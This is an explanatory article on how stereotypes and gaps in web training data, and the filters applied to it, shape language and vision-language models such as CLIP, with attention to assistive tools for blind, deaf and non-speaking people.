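# Social bias and cultural gaps in the training data of language and vision-language models, and what they mean for assistive tools

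## How these models learn from the web, and which assistive tools use them

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text and then produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. A vision-language model also handles images, and learns from pictures paired with words, most often a picture on a web page and its alt text, the short description the page's author attached. The text or captioned images a model learns from are its training corpus, and for large models most of that comes from the web. Developers now build assistive tools for disabled people on these models, including apps that describe photographs to blind people, software that predicts the next word for people who type because they cannot speak, and live captions for deaf people.

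The web portrays some people mainly through stereotypes and contains little about others, including their languages, their homes and the objects they use. Researchers say a model has social bias when it portrays or treats social groups in systematically different ways. How much these stereotypes and gaps affect people who use assistive tools depends on how the models are trained and how the tools use them.

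### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models. For a text of three tokens, that is

$$P(abc) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid ab)$$

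where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the tokens in order and the upright bar means "given". Each further token adds one more factor. During training the program works through the corpus, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) so that this token would have received a little more. To write, it picks a token according to its own probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

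This procedure rewards only agreement with the corpus. Suppose that in some corpus "the nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. The usual penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. The average penalty is 0.33 for a model that assigns 0.9 to "she" and 0.1 to "he", and 0.69 for one that assigns 0.5 to each, so training pushes the model towards 0.9 for "she". If a tool then always chooses the most probable word, it will write "she" every time. A phrase that occurs only three times in the corpus, by contrast, hardly changes the model's parameters.

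### Scoring an image against a text

CLIP, one of the most widely used vision-language models, scores how well a text fits an image but does not generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To cover many visual concepts, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so objects rarely named there were less likely to be included by that route.

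CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space of hundreds of dimensions, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Radford and colleagues trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Combining every image in a batch with every text gives more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the rest.

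This example compares a photo of a white cane, the long cane many blind people use to find their way, with three candidate labels. The vectors below are invented and have three numbers each. All have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The photo's vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Candidate label | Vector | Cosine with the photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
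| "A photo of a white cane" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 90.7% |
| "A photo of a walking stick" | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 | 9.2% |
| "A photo of an umbrella" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.1% |

The last column is calculated with softmax, which divides each cosine by a "temperature" (here 0.07, the value at which Radford and colleagues started theirs), takes the exponential, and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials for the three labels. The white cane label has the highest value. This is called zero-shot classification because the task needed no labelled examples of canes.

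The percentages always add up to 100 across the available labels. Removing the white cane label raises the walking stick from 9% to 99%, although its cosine stays the same. A high percentage therefore means that a label fits better than the others, not that it is right. The position of the white-cane vector depends on captions that named white canes. If there were few such captions, or if pictures of white canes were captioned only "woman in a park", training would have done little to bring that text close to those pictures. With a cosine of 0.75 instead of 0.96, the white cane would score below the walking stick.

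### Writing a description, and what post-training adds

Radford and colleagues had first tried to train a model to write the caption, which is hard because many different sentences can accompany the same picture. The model learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contains, in no particular order. Switching from predicting words to matching images with captions improved efficiency a further fourfold.

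Later systems mix the approaches, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes of the field in general. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design with an image encoder, a language model, and a small "merger" between them that compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token. In the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the language model takes these visual tokens as input alongside the words and continues from there. Each word of the description therefore depends on the image as well as on the words before it.

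Such a model needs no list of labels and can mention anything, including things that are not in the picture. Output that the input does not support is called hallucination. When the photo is blurred or the object is rare, the model gets little information from the image and can choose the next word based on what usually follows the previous words in the corpus. Models that describe images can also still rely on training to match images with text. The developers of Qwen 2.5 VL first gave its image encoder CLIP-style training, then trained all three parts together on questions about images. A gap in captioned web images can enter a describing model through its encoder, though the joint training may also fill it.

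Post-training comes after this main phase and teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no post-training, named George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had post-training, answered in two sentences.

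Lambert distinguishes three training methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, token by token. Preference fine-tuning works on whole responses. People or other models compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer and away from the kind they reject. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers have used preference fine-tuning for safety since early on, so a model may stop producing a stereotype at this stage, though the underlying association may remain.

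### Two faults in the data and the harms they cause

When a model treats a group badly, people often blame "biased data", a term that covers two problems needing different fixes. The group may appear in the training data but be stereotyped, or it may be nearly absent, which is called under-representation.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a hypothetical example to show that collecting more data fixes some biases but not others. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. Her colleague's program for predicting which job candidates are suitable seldom picks women, and adding more records of women changes nothing. His records contain human raters' verdicts instead of the candidates' real qualifications, so the added records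 teach the program the same bias.

Even when its training data is accurate, a model can reinforce stereotypes or work poorly for small groups. In 2018, women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and an image search for "CEO" that matched this figure could still reinforce a stereotype. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, and think that the people affected should have a say in whether it is acceptable. A group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, which may be too few examples for the model to work well for that group. Web collections are usually far from representative. About 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on them was worse at recognising bridegrooms from India and Pakistan than those from North America and Western Europe.

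Stereotyped portrayal tends to cause representational harm, in which a model's output demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, gives the example of language models that refer to women doctors as if the word "doctor" excluded women. Under-representation tends to cause a quality-of-service gap, in which a tool works less well for one group of users than for another. The review's examples of this gap come largely from speech recognition, where people whose speech the system handles badly have to change the way they talk or lose the benefit of the tool.

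This is only a tendency. Absence can also be a representational harm. Shelby and colleagues give the example of a user who searched for lesbian weddings and got straight ones, and *Back to the Communities* (2025) also counts the failure to portray a community as a representational harm. Stereotypes can also produce outright errors. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues tested which of two occupations a model would link to "he" or "she" in sentences with only one correct reading. Llama 3 8B, scored only on its next-word probabilities, was right 94% of the time when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and 67% of the time when it went against it.

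### The assistive tools

Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) report in *Innovation for Access* that 79% of the blind and low-vision people in a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind used image description. They also cover captions and augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), meaning devices and software for people who cannot rely on speech.

| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out |
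|---|---|---|
| Be My AI | A photo, then follow-up questions or more photos | A written description and answers |
| Seeing AI | The camera view, a saved photo, a scanned page or a barcode | Spoken text, a short or detailed description, a product name, answers about a document |
| AAC word prediction | The letters or words typed so far | Likely next words, for the user to select and the device to speak |
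| Writing and reading help | A draft, or a passage that is hard to read | Corrections and rewordings, or a summary or simpler version |
| Captioning | Other people's speech, live or recorded | Text for someone who cannot hear it or follow it easily |
| Dictation | The user's own speech | Text in a message or document |

Be My AI is part of the Be My Eyes app, which also connects blind people with sighted volunteers. It runs on OpenAI's GPT models, according to the Be My Eyes help page *Be My AI*. In OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, the company's technology chief, Jesper Hvirring Henriksen, said that older, basic image recognition applications "only tell you what's in front of you", whereas GPT-4 could discuss it. Seeing AI began in 2017 as a Microsoft research project and has separate functions, called channels. Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* lists channels for short text, documents,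 products, scenes, people, currency, colours, handwriting and light. Errors in different channels may therefore come from different models.

AAC prediction uses the next-word formula most directly, since it shows the user the most probable words. Captioning and dictation both use speech recognition, which learns from recordings and transcripts and has to choose between words that sound alike. Someone who dictates can catch a mistake because they know what they said, but a deaf person reading captions may have nothing to compare them with.

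### From the web to the user

The web's influence reaches users through a training corpus, a model and a tool, and something changes at each stage. Data filtering automatically removes some material before training, and post-training alters what the model will say. The tool's maker chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and may block some answers. Users then bring photographs and questions unlike those used to test the tool. A skewed corpus therefore does not prove that the model is skewed, nor does a skewed model prove that a given app fails anyone.

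*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a standard measure of bias in word vectors with unequal treatment in applications, across several tasks and languages. The two were positively correlated only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, asked the same question about CLIP. They took ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias, joined each to the same language model, and trained only the connecting part, using the same data each time. They tested the ten systems on captioning images and answering questions about them. None of the 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished system was statistically significant, though the strongest was 0.61.

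That is weaker evidence of a break in the chain than it sounds. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The models also became nearly alike during training, with the average similarity between their image representations rising from 0.940 to 0.994. All ten could share a bias and the correlation would still be near zero.

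Sivakumar and colleagues got a very different result for language models. They measured how much more often a model picked an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female, first from its next-word probabilities and then from its answers to a written question. Across 40 occupations, the two patterns matched closely in Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models, with correlations of 0.94 or higher. The amount of bias could still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average gap fell from 22% to 10% when the model answered a question, but the same occupations remained skewed toward the same gender. The result probably differs from the one for CLIP because prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, whereas Ramos and colleagues trained a new component between their two measurements.

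In *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models*, a Microsoft Research talk, Massiceti reports tests of 25 versions of CLIP on photographs taken by blind people. The team also counted how often captions in three large corpora mention objects such as guide canes, and examined three systems that use CLIP. The captions rarely mentioned these objects, CLIP recognised them less reliably than common objects, and all three systems struggled with them. Together, these findings are stronger evidence that gaps in training data affect the systems that use CLIP than any one of them would be alone, but nobody retrained CLIP with more such captions to see whether the gap in recognition would close. Massiceti names Seeing AI and Be My Eyes as examples of the kind of tool that could be affected, but the tests covered the models, not the apps.

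## What web collections contain and what filters remove

Most large training corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls billions of web pages and regularly publishes copies of them. Developers then discard most of what they download. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) notes that filtering and removing duplicates cut the Common Crawl data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. What remained made up about 60% of the model's training data. A corpus can therefore contain little text from a group because its members put little on the web, the crawler missed their pages, or a filter removed them.

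### Who writes and photographs the web

In Common Crawl's snapshot of July 2026, an automatic detector labelled 40.6% of pages English, 1.35% Turkish, 0.70% Persian and 0.65% Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, lists Khmer, the language of Cambodia, at 0.009%. Tagalog has 0.010%, partly because the Philippine web is mostly in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of a slightly earlier count with its share of the world's speakers. The last column below shows the first share divided by the share of speakers.

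| Language | Common Crawl pages | Speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

These counts are rough. The survey firm W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.6% in July 2026. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, so the result depends on how a survey treats those sites. *M-GATE* points out that Common Crawl's language detector probably misses a good deal of Arabic because of the language's many dialects and the way the software handles its script.

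For languages with little text online, the gap with English is so wide that filtering doesn't matter much. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that mC4, a 101-language corpus drawn from Common Crawl, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese. Tens of millions of people speak Javanese, but its share of the corpus is only about as long as a few novels.

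The geographic origin of pages is harder to establish. Common Crawl sorts its pages by the ending of the web address. In early 2026, European endings accounted for 29.7% of pages, Asian ones for 8.9%, South American ones for 3.0% and African ones for 0.6%. Another 45% ended in .com or .net, which sites anywhere can use. Dodge and colleagues looked up the server locations for 175,000 pages of C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot, and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. Nigeria, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had 0.03% as many pages as the United States. Some of that difference is an artefact of the method, since Nigerian sites may well rent servers abroad.

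Even within American and British English, a narrow set of people wrote much of the text that developers value most. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) reviewed the usual sources of this text in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that one user of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and at least three others had voted for. As of 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29. In an open copy of that corpus, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets were among the most common. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff.

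Collecting captioned images narrows the selection further, because somebody has to write the caption. Alt text exists mainly so that screen readers can describe pictures to blind people, but many site owners write it to rank higher in search results, and many write none. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million popular home pages that found no alt text on 22.1% of images, and useless text such as "blank" on 10.9% of the images that had any. Another study found alt text in 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets. Online shops routinely write captions, and they were among the most common sources in the image collection that Hong and colleagues examined. A shop's picture usually shows a new product against a plain background, unlike most photographs people take at home.

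Researchers know only roughly where web images come from. Hong and colleagues traced the servers behind a million image-text pairs and found an overwhelming majority in the United States, though they warn that this may partly reflect where they sent their queries from. Pictures of a country may also be taken by visitors. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, examined a test set with 100 photographs for each of 36 languages and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 photographs from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

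### Whether a larger crawl is a more varied one

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a collection of billions of web pages may not include everybody. Access to the internet is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write more of what is online. Crawlers miss some discussions, and filters remove some of the pages collected. The paper argued that people with dominant views are more likely to remain in the data at every step. A crawl ten times larger will have the same proportions if it selects pages in the same way. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect no more data than they can document.

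Duplication also makes collections look more varied than they are. More than half the documents in widely used English corpora such as the Pile and RedPajama have at least one copy in the same corpus, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

Bender and colleagues went further and said that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English web data than in the population. This is harder to establish than the point about proportions because it requires comparing the views in a corpus with the views people hold. Figures on who has internet access don't provide that comparison.

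A small share of the training data may be adequate if it contains enough examples. Persian makes up only 0.70% of Common Crawl, but *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that this is enough that the language does not lack digital text, and that the shortage is in text annotated for training and testing. This argument is weaker for Khmer or Javanese, and it does not address stereotypes.

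Google researchers gave another reply with ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP. They trained it on more than a billion pairs of images and alt text with little filtering, on the view that enough data makes up for noisy captions. This is plausible for random errors, which largely cancel out, but more data does not average away a bias, because its errors lean the same way. Testing either reply requires training experiments, which have since reached 100 billion pairs.

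The crawl's proportions have changed over time. Common Crawl's figures show that between 2009 and 2026 the share of pages on .com or .net domains fell from 80% to 45%, while the share on African domains rose from 0.03% to 0.61%. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has also invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses, to counter the over-representation of English. This fits Bender and colleagues' argument fairly well, since the crawl becomes more varied when the way of choosing pages changes.

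### Sexualised captions in LAION-400M

A group can also appear in large numbers and still be badly portrayed. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a collection of 413.9 million image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Volunteers released it that year as an open substitute for the data behind CLIP, which OpenAI kept private. When the three researchers typed ordinary words into the collection's search page, "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) all brought up images from pornographic websites.

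The search page used CLIP to rank its results, so CLIP's associations could have pushed those images to the top. Birhane and colleagues therefore also searched the captions directly. They took every pair whose caption contained a given word and checked whether the caption or web address also contained one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot".

| Word in the caption | Pairs found | Share with a listed term |
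|---|---|---|
| "Desi" (of South Asian origin) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| "Latina" | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| "Nun" | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These percentages are imprecise. "Hot" and "adult" have innocent uses, and the count has no comparison with neutral words. It also differs sharply from LAION's own automatic labels, which marked 9,327 of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs with a listed term as unlikely to be explicit and only 164 as explicit. Either the labels missed most of the pornography or the word search caught many harmless pairs, and the counts alone are not enough to tell how much each error contributed. The researchers also picked words such as "Desi" because searches for them had returned bad results, so the figures do not describe the whole collection. They do show that thousands of captions link words for South Asian and Latin American women to sexual terms, and that all of these captions had passed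 a CLIP-based filter.

Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows, so a later audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), used software to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of the nearly 200 million people it detected in the images.

### How a filter changes a group's share

Suppose a group wrote 100 of the 1,000 documents in a crawl, and a filter keeps 40% of the group's documents and 60% of everyone else's. That leaves 40 documents from the group and 540 from the others. The group's share has fallen from 10% to 40/580, or 6.9%. In general,

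$$s' = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-s)\,q}$$

where $s$ is the group's share before filtering, $s'$ its share afterwards, $p$ the fraction of its documents that pass and $q$ the fraction of all other documents that pass. If $p$ and $q$ are equal, the share stays the same, however much the filter removes.

Corpora usually go through several filters, and small differences in pass rates compound. A further filter with the same two pass rates would leave 16 of the group's original 100 documents and 324 documents from the rest. The group's share would then be 4.7%, less than half of what it was before filtering.

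### Language identification

Filtering commonly begins with software that guesses the language of each page. For C4, the developers kept a page only if the program langdetect gave it at least a 99% probability of being English. A threshold like this can remove unusual English text, such as pages that mix in another language or use dialect spellings, because the program is less certain about it. *AboutMe* (2024) tested English-language and quality filters on the self-descriptions of people who run websites, and found that they removed different proportions depending on the topic and the region the person came from.

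Language identification also lets in the wrong material. Birhane and colleagues, citing another team's audit, report that CCAligned, a collection of matching web pages in 119 languages, had notable amounts of pornographic text in 11 of them. Such text made up 24% of the English–Oromo part. The data available for Oromo may therefore be both scarce and poor. Common Crawl and several partners, including groups of speakers, released a benchmark in 109 languages to measure how well language detectors work on real web pages (Common Crawl, *CommonLID*, 2026).

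### Word blocklists

The next filter on C4 removed every page that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words. The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, where blocking too much does little harm. Dodge and colleagues recreated C4 with and without this filter and found that it cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The removed documents were therefore about three times as long as the rest on average, as one would expect, since a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

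Dodge and colleagues then used software to sort 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of that sample was therefore material the filter was meant to catch, but the filter also removed pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage.

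The largest differences were between dialects. A program estimated the English dialect of each document. It had been trained on 60 million tweets matched to census data on where their authors lived.

| Estimated variety of English | Documents removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's documents. The removal rates imply that it would have made up about 0.11% without the blocklist, so the blocklist worsened a severe shortage that mostly existed before it ran. The English detector, which ran earlier, may have removed some of these documents. The dialect program was trained on tweets and may also have missed the dialect in longer, more formal text. Removing the blocklist, as Dodge and colleagues recommend, would keep more of these documents,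 but they would still be rare.

### Quality classifiers

A blocklist looks for bad words. A quality classifier estimates how closely a page resembles text that the developers already consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to tell such reference texts from random pages of Common Crawl. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference texts. It is a logistic regression, which computes

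$$P(\text{high quality}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

where each $x$ records how often a word or short phrase occurs in the page, each $w$ is the weight training gave to it, and $b$ is a constant. Phrases typical of the reference texts raise the result and phrases typical of random web pages lower it. The rebuilt classifier told the two kinds of text apart with 91.7% accuracy.

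To see whose writing scored well, the researchers compared similar texts by people from many places. They collected 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools and matched the schools to census data. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better educated areas scored higher, though each difference was modest. With the other factors held equal, a school in a wholly urban county scored 6.9 percentage points above one in a wholly rural county, and a doubling of local house prices was associated with a one-point increase. Together, the factors accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools. But rural, poorer schools are at a disadvantage on several factors at once, and the sample leaves out places too poor to have a school newspaper online.

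Subject and style affected scores more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. This may matter little for an ordinary chatbot, but people who communicate through AAC devices mostly write conversation, which is full of these words.

The scores did not track accuracy or writing skill very well. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Scores on essays from an English proficiency exam depended far more on the assigned question than on the examiner's grade, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. The study could not measure how many documents OpenAI lost in this way, because it used a copy of the filter and had no access to the original or its results. Later developers have used different classifiers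 and reference texts, and each choice would have to be tested separately.

### CLIP-score thresholds

CLIP has been the most influential filter for captioned images. Developers use it to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, then discard pairs below a threshold. LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3. DataComp, a public project for comparing filtering methods, kept the highest-scoring 30% of its pool, which for one version of CLIP meant a threshold of 0.243. Real pairs score much lower than the invented white-cane example did, so small differences in score determine which pairs are kept.

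A low CLIP score can mean that the caption is wrong, or that it correctly names something rare in CLIP's training data, such as a white cane. The developers of LAION and DataComp trained new CLIP-style models on the image-caption pairs that the old model had kept, so filtering out white canes would leave even fewer of them in the new models' training data.

To test who gets removed, Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from its unfiltered pool. The filter uses OpenAI's CLIP model to check whether captions match their pictures. The clearest result was that it also favored English, as expected given that CLIP was trained on English captions. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed, compared with 30% of all pairs, so English would make up about 57% of the filtered collection. Pairs from websites with non-Western country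 domains had the lowest pass rates. Among English captions alone, the difference between regions was smaller but remained.

For gender, they ran face-recognition software on 100,000 images and kept the 11,000 with a single face. There were 42.1% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from 41% to 38%. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms.

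Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for a pattern in which groups that were already scarce lose more to filtering. The pattern holds for gender and languages, but not for ethnicity in their data. Images that the software grouped as White made up two-thirds of the total but passed less often than those it grouped as Black or Latino, and those it grouped as Asian passed least often. The study also does not show why a group's images fail. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate, so some groups' images may fail more often because they appear more on websites with careless captions. Whatever the reason, the images are missing from the data used to train the model.

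### What English-only filtering does to a model

Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether filtering makes a noticeable difference in the finished model by training models on filtered and unfiltered data. They used SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, and image-caption pairs from WebLI, Google's private collection of web images. They trained some models only on pairs with English captions, some on pairs in all languages, and some on the same worldwide images with every caption machine-translated into English. There were three models of each kind, each trained on 10 billion pairs to keep the amount of training equal.

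| Zero-shot test | English only | All languages | All, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The English-only filter improved results on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly Western, and worsened them on the landmarks. Developers mostly judged the filter by ImageNet, which helps explain why they adopted it. The filter hardly changed average accuracy on household objects, but it widened the gap between rich and poor homes. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of objects in the homes with the highest incomes and 29.9% in those with the lowest, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the model trained on worldwide images with translated captions, so the filter accounts for about 5 of the 32.5 points.

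Much of the benefit appeared only after translation. The tests named objects and landmarks in English, and a model that learned about a Brazilian cathedral from Portuguese captions may not connect it with the English name. Another test did not use these names and measured only whether the country a photograph came from could be predicted from the image encoder's output. On that test, the untranslated worldwide data did about as well as the translated version, and both clearly beat English-only data.

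A fairly simple change to the training schedule avoids the trade-off. A model trained on the translated worldwide data, then on English data for the last sixth of the run, scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 45.9% on landmarks. That matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by two points on landmarks. Training in the opposite order lowered ImageNet accuracy. Filtering by similarity score does not have to favour English either. Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing about 60% of the pairs with a scoring model trained on worldwide data, and the main results held.

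### Newer corpora, and private ones

Recent audits have looked more at languages other than English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched the pages of FineWeb-2, a large multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, to a list of state media outlets. The outlets supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen, 6.8% in Khmer and 5.3% in Arabic. A corpus in a small language can therefore contain little text and also rely heavily on what one or a few governments publish. Removing the state media would reduce this bias but leave even less text. These page counts don't show whether models repeat the governments' views.

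*Infini-News* (2026) covers 1.3 billion articles that Common Crawl gathered from news sites over ten years. Five smaller languages had ten thousand to a million times fewer articles per month than the largest. In some months the crawler found only one publisher in such a language, or none, so one website going offline can remove all of a language's news from the collection.

The ready-to-use datasets that developers share contain a larger share of English than the crawl does. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that, by volume, 57.4% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are only in English and 0.2% are in Arabic.

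All these audits depend on published data, and even published datasets can become incomplete. LAION distributed web addresses instead of images, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could recover only 90.7% of the pairs in LAION-400M. The training data for the leading commercial models is not public. OpenAI has not released the data behind CLIP or fully described how it filtered it, and it has not released the training data for the GPT models behind Be My AI. Commercial developers may use filters like the ones tested here, or better ones, and they may buy or commission data to fill the gaps. Outsiders can study such a model only through its behaviour, which rarely shows whether a failure began with the web data, a filter or a later stage of training.

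## How stereotypes pass from training data into models

LAION-400M, however, is public, as are several CLIP models trained on it. Researchers can therefore count how often a word appears with pictures of women or men, then check whether the trained model links the word to the same gender. Other teams have changed a model's training data and retrained it, which tests cause more directly. Nearly all of this work is about gender.

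### From co-occurrence to association

Two things co-occur when they turn up together, such as the word "nurse" in a caption and a woman in the picture. A language model absorbs co-occurrence because next-word prediction rewards it for matching the proportions of its corpus. CLIP's training leads to a slightly different quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

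$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \ln \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

In an invented collection of 1,000 image-text pairs, 400 pictures show women and another 400 show men. The word "nurse" occurs in ten captions, eight for pictures of women and two for pictures of men. If the word were unrelated to gender, the expected count would be four for each. The PMI of "nurse" with women is therefore ln(8/4), or 0.69, and with men it is ln(2/4), or −0.69.

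*Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) shows that when CLIP's training objective is fully optimized, the score for an image-text pair (its cosine similarity divided by the temperature) equals the pair's PMI plus a constant. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same result for a family of models that learn by telling real pairs from false ones. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the PMI gap of 1.39 between women and men in this example would become a cosine similarity gap of about 0.10.

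Real encoders only approximate this ideal, and a word that appears in ten captions gives them little data to learn from. Still, the result explains how CLIP can learn a stereotype even when training works as intended and all ten captions are accurate.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Testing this on real data requires knowing who is in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues used the object detector YOLO11 to draw 276.8 million boxes around people. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A person checked 200 images and found the detections correct in 82.5% of them. The detector had boxed something that was not a person in 10% and missed someone in 7.5%.

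Three vision-language models then labelled the perceived gender in three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team picked 100,000 boxes, mostly ones on which the three models agreed, and used 80% of them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest of the collection. The classifier scored 97.2% on boxes held back from training, though that partly measures agreement with the models that supplied the labels. On two outside datasets with human labels, it scored 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 images. They never disagreed with the classifier about whether someone was male or female, but they sometimes chose "unclear" where it had guessed from clothing. The labels describe appearance and allow for only two genders.

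The labels for race and ethnicity are less reliable. The team trained that classifier in much the same way, on people from images whose captions contained a country name or another related term. Its agreement with the two human labellers averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the labellers' agreement with each other was 0.65. The classifier is therefore about as good as another human labeller, but people often disagree about a stranger's ethnicity from a picture.

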